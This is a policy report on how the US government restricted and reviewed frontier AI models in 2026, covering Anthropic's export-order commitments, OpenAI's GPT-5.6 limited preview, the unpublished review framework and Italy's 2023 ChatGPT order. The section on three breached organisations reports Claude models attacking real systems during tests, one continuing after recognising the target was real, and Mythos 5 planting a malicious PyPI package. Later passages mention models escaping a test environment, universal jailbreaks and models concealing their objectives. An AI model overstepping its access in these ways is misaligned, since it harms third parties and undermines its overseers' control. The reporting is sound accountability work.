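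Several of its twelve questions bear on the commitments. The members asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement, how long the decision would take and who in the administration would make it. They asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had tested them all to the same standard.

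They offered a classified meeting and asked for a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick restored the approved organisations' access to Mythos 5. When he lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Without published criteria for lifting the requirement, Anthropic also has little guidance on what would bring it back.

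### What outsiders can check

Some of what Anthropic has done since July is public and can be compared with its promises. Much of the rest happens privately between the company and officials.

| Commitment | Public acts since 1 July | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks | Opened a channel for jailbreak reports; reviewed its past cybersecurity tests | How many serious jailbreaks people reported and how fast Anthropic fixed them |
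| Report malicious activity, significant jailbreaks and misuse | Published three security incidents on 30 July | What Anthropic told officials, and when |
| Share new safeguards for testing | Announced changes to its biology and cybersecurity safeguards | Whether officials tested the changes |
| Share threat reports before publication | None that an outsider could observe | Whether officials received the reports early |
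| Provide teams and computing power for joint research | Anthropic set no figures or dates to check against | The size of the teams and the amount of computing power |

The reporting channel on HackerOne is the easiest commitment to confirm, because any security researcher can use it. Anthropic also said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The reports go to Anthropic, which promised the government it would pass on the significant ones, but only officials know whether it does. Early testing of newer Claude models falls under the government's later review framework.

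### Safeguards that block less

The classifiers changed more than anything else Anthropic had promised to work on, mostly by blocking less. At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic says the model can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, so the company chose to block too much at first and refine the classifier later.

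On 7 August Anthropic released a narrower version of the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about lab results and symptoms now get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains of little use for professional drug research.

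The cybersecurity safeguards followed on 1 September, when Anthropic also released new models. Some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Developers had complained a lot about these interruptions, and one business founder told Axios that they were partly why his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

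It is not clear whether this weakened the protection Anthropic had added to get Fable 5 back on sale. A classifier can interrupt less because it is better at telling attackers from defenders, or because its maker tolerates more risk. The change was no surprise, since Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve, and had said in its June post that it would try to reduce false alarms. But the 60% figure does not show whether the classifier still blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, which is the more important question.

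Anthropic may not have had to show officials the changes. It promised to share the safeguards that accompany major new models and any new safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks. Neither promise clearly applies if it relaxes a classifier on a model already on sale because the classifier annoys customers. Lutnick's broader phrase about addressing security risks might cover such a change, but nobody has published what that phrase requires. This gap is serious because the safeguard was the most concrete change Anthropic made to secure the models' return.

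### Wider access to Mythos 5

On 21 August Anthropic also made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its product for defending software, and said the model would soon be in partners' security tools. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and plans to expand the Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic vets security professionals. A similar programme gives vetted life scientists less restrictive safeguards for biology work.

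These steps fit Anthropic's statement in early July that Fable 5 would block penetration testing and exploit writing until the company had better ways to limit them to "known good actors". Officials drew up Annex A, but by August Anthropic was legally free to widen access itself. Its relevant commitment, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos and Fable, does not on its face require the government's consent.

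### Three breached organisations

The hardest test of the commitments came at the end of July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation. It published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

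All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environments. The models were also running without the usual classifiers because the purpose was to measure what they could do.

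In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it collected there to go further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

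Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began. On 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in. It also informed the team that runs PyPI and began talks with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, about an outside review. Anthropic published quickly, a week after the review began, but the earliest incidents dated from April, and it admits that closer monitoring of the tests would have caught the problem sooner.

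Whether Anthropic also had to report the incidents to the government depends on whose version of the commitments applies. Anthropic's own wording covers significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but nobody had jailbroken Claude and no customer had misused it. Lutnick's phrase, "malicious activity", better describes a model planting malware, at least for Mythos 5, one of the two models his letter covers. Anthropic regards the incidents mainly as operational failures because the models believed they were in a simulation. Its post does not mention telling any government agency, though officials could have heard privately. It is unclear whether the Mythos 5 incident happened before or after the commitments of 30 June.

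A second incident with Mythos 5 came to light on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Supporting government testing before release was one of Anthropic's main promises, but such testing can evidently cause harm if the test environment is not secure.

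Anthropic has since warned investors, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are might decline (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such a decline would weaken its promise to be proactive about security risks, because it would be less able to detect them.

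### No public objection from Commerce

There is no public sign that Commerce has accused Anthropic of breaking a commitment, even after the July incidents, which Reuters expected to add to the pressure in Washington for better control of AI security risks. There is also no sign that Commerce has brought back the licence requirement, and this is fairly reliable evidence that it hasn't. BIS does not publish is-informed letters, but a new worldwide requirement would be hard to hide because Anthropic would have to shut out foreign users again. A private complaint, or a warning that led Anthropic to change something quietly, would not have such a visible effect.

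The share prospectus provides some further evidence, because a company selling shares has to warn investors about serious risks. Reuters saw a copy in early October. Its account, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026), mentions the president's February order to stop using Anthropic's models, the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the June export restrictions, but no later dispute with Commerce. Anthropic did warn that actions like the June order could happen again and seriously damage its reputation however they ended.

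## OpenAI's GPT-5.6: a limited release at the government's request

In his letters to Anthropic, Lutnick named the models, the restriction and eventually the terms for lifting it. The government published no order for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and no document comparable to those letters has come to light. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes a request that grew out of conversations between the company and two White House offices.

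### How the request came about

OpenAI had been showing officials the new model for about a month before its launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House on 3 June, the day after the president signed the executive order on voluntary reviews. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI was pleased with the order but wanted the president to put CAISI in charge of the evaluations because the center already had the expertise to test advanced models.

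By 24 June, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its science and technology office had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration built its framework for testing new models. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

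Altman also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick that Wednesday. Axios' source said that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* gives a harsher version, in which Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without agencies' prior approval. Both versions come from unnamed sources, but in both Lutnick expected approval before release. He had shut off Anthropic's models twelve days earlier, so even a mild remark from him would have carried weight.

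Officials cited the model's hacking ability. Axios' source called it "Mythos-like", and a CNN report carried by Hiru News said that OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Mythos. The test results are more mixed. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three versions, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one benchmark of exploit writing. But Irregular, the security firm that also supplied Anthropic's test environments, found Sol's offensive abilities equal to or slightly stronger than those of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling. Sol solved 19 of Irregular's 197 problems on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, and GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of those flaws. These results, which OpenAI published in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), suggest a smaller advance than the comparison with Mythos implies.

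### About twenty approved companies

OpenAI opened the limited preview on Friday 26 June, giving around 20 companies access to all three versions (Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the cheap, fast Luna) through the programming interface and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Ordinary ChatGPT users did not get access.

OpenAI described the vetting of these companies in different ways. Its public post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI simply told the government who they were. In a memo to staff the day before, quoted by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman was explaining to his own employees why they could not launch and had little reason to exaggerate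 the government's part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reports, from a company briefing, that the first users were customers the government had approved.

OpenAI sent officials a list of names and got feedback on it. Its executives could not explain how the White House reached its decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI did not name the partners or say what kinds of organisation they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It planned to add more partners the following week, including some outside the United States.

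OpenAI knew it might need to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, it did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the number to around 20. The same day, Lutnick cleared more than 100 organisations to use Mythos 5.

### Testing and general release

CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer CAISI's questions. Altman told CNBC (2026) that officials "would test and find things", and that OpenAI either fixed what they found or argued that the behaviour was good. He said he had worked with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

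Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three versions would go on general sale that Thursday, 9 July. They did, thirteen days after the preview began, which matched the hope Altman expressed in his memo for a wider release a "couple of weeks later".

### What OpenAI gave

OpenAI gave the government four things:

- Delay. It held back the general release for thirteen days.
- A vetted list of users. It submitted its partners' names and offered the models only to those officials accepted.
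- Access for testing. It previewed the models for officials before launch and let CAISI test them during the preview.
- Staff time. It kept technical experts in Washington while the testing went on.

It also changed the models in response to the testing, though no official is known to have required any particular change.

All four ended with the general release or before it, and no source shows a duty that lasted beyond 9 July. Altman predicted, but did not promise, that the process would go more smoothly with the next model. OpenAI kept working with the administration on the review framework meant to replace such requests, as it had offered to do in its June post. Some safeguards also stayed in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the versions released that month had the same set of safeguards as in July, but OpenAI attributes this to its own risk assessment and not to any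 agreement.

Press reports in early July said that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake in the company. If so, the company might have offered something much more lasting than a limited release. Altman told CNBC that the reports contained many inaccuracies and that any such stake was unrelated to the right approach to regulation. Nothing published ties the proposal to the release of GPT-5.6.

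### Whether the delay changed the product

OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safeguards, at each stage. The safeguard design is mostly the same in both cards. OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. In Sol and Terra, new classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second system checks it. Two other filters scan conversations for biology and hacking content, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep making dangerous requests.

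| | Preview card, 26 June | General release card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |
| Share of high-risk cybersecurity test cases flagged | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Share of high-risk biology test cases flagged | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Success rate of the best broad jailbreak from automated testing, after fixes | 0% | 0% |
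| Option to retry a blocked request on a weaker model | Not mentioned | Available in ChatGPT and Codex |
| Limits on high-risk entities and countries | Not mentioned | OpenAI is taking additional steps |

On these figures, the filters caught no more in July than in June. The clearest sign of a change is how readily they block. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. That comparison is with older models, not the June preview, so some or all of the increase may already have been present in June. But OpenAI's emphasis did shift. In June it hoped that feedback from the preview would help it reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. In July it said it was starting conservatively, accepted that harmless users would notice, and offered them a weaker model instead.

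The delay therefore probably made the product somewhat more cautious without changing its basic design. It is unclear how much of this was due to the government. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) notes that Altman did not describe the changes. Four private firms were also trying to break the safeguards during those weeks, having started on 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. The July card describes their work and that of the UK AI Security Institute, but its chapter on safeguards does not mention CAISI. The card also omits the June card's statement that the government had asked for a limited preview.

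The UK institute, according to the July card, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to launch. These are techniques that work across many requests. The institute often developed them within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

GPT-5.6 went on sale anyway, whereas Amazon's report of one jailbreak had helped take Fable 5 off the market. GPT-5.6 could not have launched if officials had required the unbreakable guardrails they reportedly first demanded of Anthropic. They may have dropped that requirement by July, as the settlement with Anthropic suggests, or never applied it to OpenAI. There are no public criteria that would show which happened.

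### Whether anyone gave approval

On 7 July Axios reported, citing one source, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. The official cited the June executive order's ban on mandatory licensing.

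Much of the coverage continued to describe an approval. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, attributed the clearance to Axios, while Quartz (2026) stated it as fact. Such repetition adds little evidence. Smillie's article adds more because it reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from US government leadership, so the claim does not rest only on an anonymous source.

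OpenAI's position falls between the two. It called the preview a short-term step taken at the government's request and the surest way to a broad release within weeks. It also said this kind of government access should not become the "long-term default", and complained that the process kept its best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Altman told employees that OpenAI had said as much to the government. The company never claimed that a law required it to wait.

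The White House is right about the law, since no statute or order required OpenAI to ask permission. But the official's statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval or with the reports of what Lutnick told him. Most likely, OpenAI judged that launching without consent would be too risky and waited until officials signalled no objection. By September, when the government had reviewed Astra, OpenAI's next major model, Altman was still calling the process voluntary, "But we of course did it," he said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

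### No order to appeal and no term to enforce

A government request is harder to challenge in court than an order. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, could ask a judge to vacate a specific order, but a company left off the GPT-5.6 list had no such order to challenge. American courts normally review only an agency's final action, and private feedback on a list of names probably does not count as one. The government could also argue, as the White House official did, that OpenAI had made the decision. OpenAI could not appeal either, because it had agreed to the request.

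The lack of a document also limits the government. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick named Anthropic's commitments and reserved the right to act if it broke them. OpenAI made no known written promise, so if it had loosened its safeguards the day after release, officials could not have accused it of a breach. They would have had to make another request or rely on an export order of doubtful legality.

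An informal request has advantages. Officials raised their concerns before OpenAI launched the model, so no customer lost a tool it already relied on, as Fable 5's customers had. The two sides also settled those concerns faster than Commerce and Anthropic did. A formal licensing process might well have taken longer than thirteen days.

Critics object mainly that outsiders cannot tell whether the process was fair. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules or public transparency. Roytburg and Nolan, who quote him, also report the worry that officials could favour some companies over others without published criteria or a way to appeal. Even David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned that departing from the president's pro-innovation strategy put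 the country at risk in its race with China.

Investors and executives interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) mostly wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, pointed out, however, that rules need benchmarks, which AI companies might learn to game.

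## The unpublished US review framework of August 2026 and the releases since

The administration was already writing general rules when OpenAI agreed to its limited preview. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June gave officials 60 days to design a review for the most capable AI models, and they finished by the 1 August deadline. They have not published the result, so the order is the only public official text on the process.

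### The order, step by step

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, describes a process with four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. A developer can raise the question while it is still building a model.
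3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although much of the press described them as a month before the public release. A developer that followed every step would wait for the government's review, release the model to its partners, and later sell it generally. The order does not limit the time between the partner release and general sale.

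The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so the order's terms would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers. The Congressional Research Service describes this as part of a wider shift from the safety concerns of President Biden's 2023 order, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

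The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. Commerce is only consulted on it, through NIST, and the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce before designating a model. CAISI, which is part of NIST and had testing agreements with the main developers, therefore has a small formal role. In June, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect.

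Section 3(c), the clause against licensing, is narrower than it seems, because section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies hold under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic ten days after the president signed the order. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had wrongly designated its model could not rely on the order to challenge the designation there.

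The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if the review was too short. Developers that take part may face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. The government would also store sensitive details of the most capable models, which could attract attackers to its systems.

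### The 90-day draft

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. That draft had a 90-day window, compared with 30 days in the signed order. O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, attributed the postponement to Trump's concern that such a policy could weaken America's technological edge. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks raised concerns.

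The Next Web called the draft's 90-day review mandatory, while Gizmodo, relaying what Axios' sources had described in May, called it a "voluntary framework". Gizmodo is probably right, because its account is based on a description of the draft itself. If so, the president shortened the review without changing its legal status.

The length of a review matters because developers release models often. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June and released its next new models on 1 September, 84 days later, so a 90-day review would have lasted longer than the gap between the two releases.

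### Choosing partners before the rules existed

At the start of July, officials and AI companies were negotiating standards for new releases, including benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Officials were already deciding who could have access, although a White House official said on 7 July that those decisions were up to the companies.

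In October the government had to describe its records for a lawsuit. Its index lists 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Of these, 27 are emails and one is a letter from the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index.

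The earliest message dates from the day before OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 preview and Lutnick approved a list of users for Mythos 5. The first few messages therefore probably concern those two models, and the Commerce letter may well be Lutnick's. The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This fits Altman's memo about approval "customer by customer". So officials were carrying out the order's fourth step five weeks before they finished the framework.

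### What officials told the companies

The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House presented the final version to a wider group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they are essentially relying on memory, according to Axios.

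What outsiders know of the contents comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, mostly at Axios:

| Question | Reported answer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What counts as state of the art or as a national security risk |
| Which version? | One as close as possible to public release | Whether a later change to the model requires another review |
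| Who reviews it? | Officials from several parts of the administration | Which offices take part and who has the final word |
| How do they protect it? | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whose employees the limits cover |
| Who gets it early? | Trusted partners | How officials choose them and whether foreign governments qualify |
| What follows a bad result? | No reported term | Whether officials can ask for a delay or a fix |
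| What continues after launch? | No process for public incident reports | Whether companies must report incidents privately |

The reported definition of a covered model is much vaguer than the measured threshold in the order. One of Axios' sources said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model. The two are compatible if the definition only prompts developers to come forward and the NSA then applies the classified benchmark. But a developer could not tell in advance whether its model was covered.

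The limits on employees' access could apply to the developer's staff or the government's. The order requires protection against insider risk while officials have a model, which suggests the limits cover government staff. The access logs would also help protect against insider risk. Theft of an unreleased model's weights could do more damage than a jailbreak of the released version.

Testing a nearly finished model is more useful than testing an early version, which may lack the safeguards that customers will get. But it leaves the developer little time to fix problems. The developer may already have set a launch date, so any problem that officials find will probably either delay the release or remain unsolved when the model is released.

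### Why open models are excluded

The framework excludes open models and, Axios reports, explicitly rules out reading anything in it as a restriction on them after their release. On safety grounds alone, one would expect the review to cover open models rather than closed ones, because a government can have a closed model switched off later but cannot recall an open one.

There are practical reasons to exclude open models. The US government has little power over the Chinese companies that make many of the leading ones, so reviewing open models would mostly burden American developers. Open models have also tended to trail the best closed ones, so reviewing the best closed models may reveal a dangerous ability before it appears in an open model. That early warning is of limited use unless officials act on it. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang advocates open models, took part in the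 August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

### Bad results and duties after launch

Neither the order nor the accounts of the August meetings mention any consequence for a model that does badly in testing. Officials could presumably use the same two tools they used in June, a request to hold the model back and an export order. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute, and notes that the order cites no such authority.

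The order's review also ends when the developer releases the model, and the order requires no monitoring, reports or further testing after that. The lack of public incident reporting drew criticism in September because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios noted that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes providers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to regulators. Unless the US framework contains a private reporting duty that no one has described, Anthropic's promises of 30 June to report malicious activity and misuse would go further than anything expected of its competitors under the general framework.

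### The releases since August

Altman confirmed in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through a government review. Axios described Astra as the first model to reach OpenAI's highest cybersecurity risk threshold, which makes it the kind of model the order was meant to cover. OpenAI had released it by 9 September, 40 days after the date on the framework. If officials began only after finishing the framework, a full 30-day review would have had to start almost at once and would have left trusted partners a head start of at most ten days. They may have begun earlier under the informal arrangements of June and July. Altman's remark does not establish how long the review took or whether it changed the model.

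The evidence on Google's Gemini 4, Meta's Muse Wonder, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is indirect. All three companies sent representatives to the August meeting and reportedly accepted the arrangement there. Anthropic had also promised officials early access in June, so it is unlikely to have withheld a new Mythos model from them.

The government's index cannot settle the matter because it does not name the models. Its last message, dated 17 September, also came before Meta released Muse Wonder and Anthropic released its two 5.2 models. The index does show that the process was active late in the summer. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asserted on 1 September that new models were moving through the review "now". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had reason to stress urgency because it was seeking a quick ruling,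 but officials were still clearing partners more than two weeks later.

Neither the index nor the August and September reporting on the framework gives a review length, delay or required change for any of these models. Developers could disclose those details themselves. The order's confidentiality terms protect a developer's model while the government has it, but do not clearly prevent the developer from publishing the dates of its own review.

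A system card is the natural place to disclose a review, but a card that does not mention one is weak evidence that none took place, as OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 showed.

### The government's reasons for secrecy

Officials at first gave little explanation for not publishing the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the White House did not respond when asked for its reasons. Officials had, however, told companies they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

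Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records with certain exceptions. It sued on 1 September, and later that month it narrowed its request in an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials still declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October they withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total, on four grounds, as Bot Mutiny reports:

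- National security: disclosure could cause "grave damage".
- A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.
- Confidential business information, which covers the partner lists.
- Privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

Officials cited the business exemption only for the partner lists. That argument is fairly strong, because a list of approved partners could reveal a developer's customers, although the names would also show whom officials favoured. For the framework itself, they cited national security, the 2015 law and the privileges.

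The national security claim relies on an exemption for classified information, but the official who spoke to Axios in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy's lawyers point out that the order classifies only the benchmarking. Officials may have classified the framework later, or may believe that parts of it reveal the benchmark, but neither possibility easily explains why they could not release a single passage. The privilege for internal deliberation fits a draft better than a finished policy, although the privilege for presidential communications may be broader. In the documents Bot Mutiny reviewed, no court had ruled on any of these grounds.

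Protect Democracy asked for records identifying the legal basis for the framework. In a partial answer, the government cited one record, a draft of the executive order dated 24 May that includes a discussion of legal authorities between the national cyber director's office and government lawyers. The framework may have no legal basis beyond the president's power to direct his own officials, which would be enough for a truly voluntary scheme but not for a licensing system.

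### Calls to publish the framework

People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI have called for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to release the text. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Several senators have also written to the administration for information, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

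Some of the arguments for publishing the framework are practical. Companies that missed the August briefing may not volunteer for a review they know nothing about, which would defeat its purpose. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, also asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could interfere with testing by bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

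If the government published everything, a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to stay below the threshold, and an attacker might learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or general capability, that officials would update over time. Developers would then know whether to expect a review without knowing how to pass it. Officials could also publish the timetable, the method for choosing partners and the consequences of a bad result without revealing anything about the benchmark.

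### Bills to replace it

Two bills before Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would begin to write parts of this practice into law. Both were newly introduced when the Center for American Progress wrote about them in August. The Center calls them early attempts to address some of the problems it describes, and it wants Congress to go further. It accepts that a president may need clear power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it would require disclosure and access to the courts, and possibly let Congress override the restriction.

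Under those limits, Commerce would have had to disclose its action against Anthropic in the June dispute, and a judge could have reviewed the reasons. A clear statutory power would also have made it unnecessary to decide whether using a hosted model is an export. That would strengthen the government's position in court, so the safeguards against misuse would matter more than they do now, when legal doubt gives officials some reason for restraint.

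Other proposals are narrower. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a July discussion draft, would introduce transparency duties, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident, which would give Congress information that the August framework apparently does not provide. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Axios reported that, as of 9 September, Congress had not passed any law on how companies should report AI incidents.

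## ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok: conditions set by European regulators

European regulators have held up AI services under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs what companies may do with information about identifiable people. The GDPR has applied since 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and was not written to deal with dangerous models. But developers train language models on huge amounts of personal data and need a lawful reason to use it, so a regulator that can stop the use of the data can often stop the service too.

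Each country has its own data protection authority, and the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads on the company's cross-border cases. Meta and X have theirs in Ireland, so they answer mainly to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). In March 2023 OpenAI had no recognised European establishment, so any national authority could act against it.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

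On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen other people's names and email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Press reports of the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of the personal data of people in Italy.

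Besides the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did nothing to check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false information about real people.

Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023) notes that, according to the Garante, ChatGPT could still operate in Italy as long as OpenAI did not process personal data through it, so the order was not formally a ban. A chat service with user accounts could not easily meet that condition, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records. OpenAI could limit the shutdown to one country because a provider can estimate a user's location from an internet address. The American order of June 2026 depended on nationality, which a provider cannot estimate that way.

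### Nine measures with deadlines

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April, met its board by video on 5 April and sent two letters over the next two days. The board set its terms on 11 April in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which lists nine measures with deadlines. The authority's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records OpenAI's response to each measure.

| Measure | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
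|---|---|---|
| Explain publicly how it uses personal data for training, and what rights people have | 30 April | Published a notice in its privacy policy and help centre |
| Let people, including non-users, object to the use of data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form |
| Let people have false information corrected, or erased if correction is impossible | 30 April | Continued research on correction; took requests by email or form |
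| Show users the notice before they register or return | 30 April | Added links at sign-up and a window for existing users |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let users opt out of training | 30 April | Added a form |
| Add an age gate to exclude minors, based on the age they declare | 30 April | Blocked under-13s; admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed |
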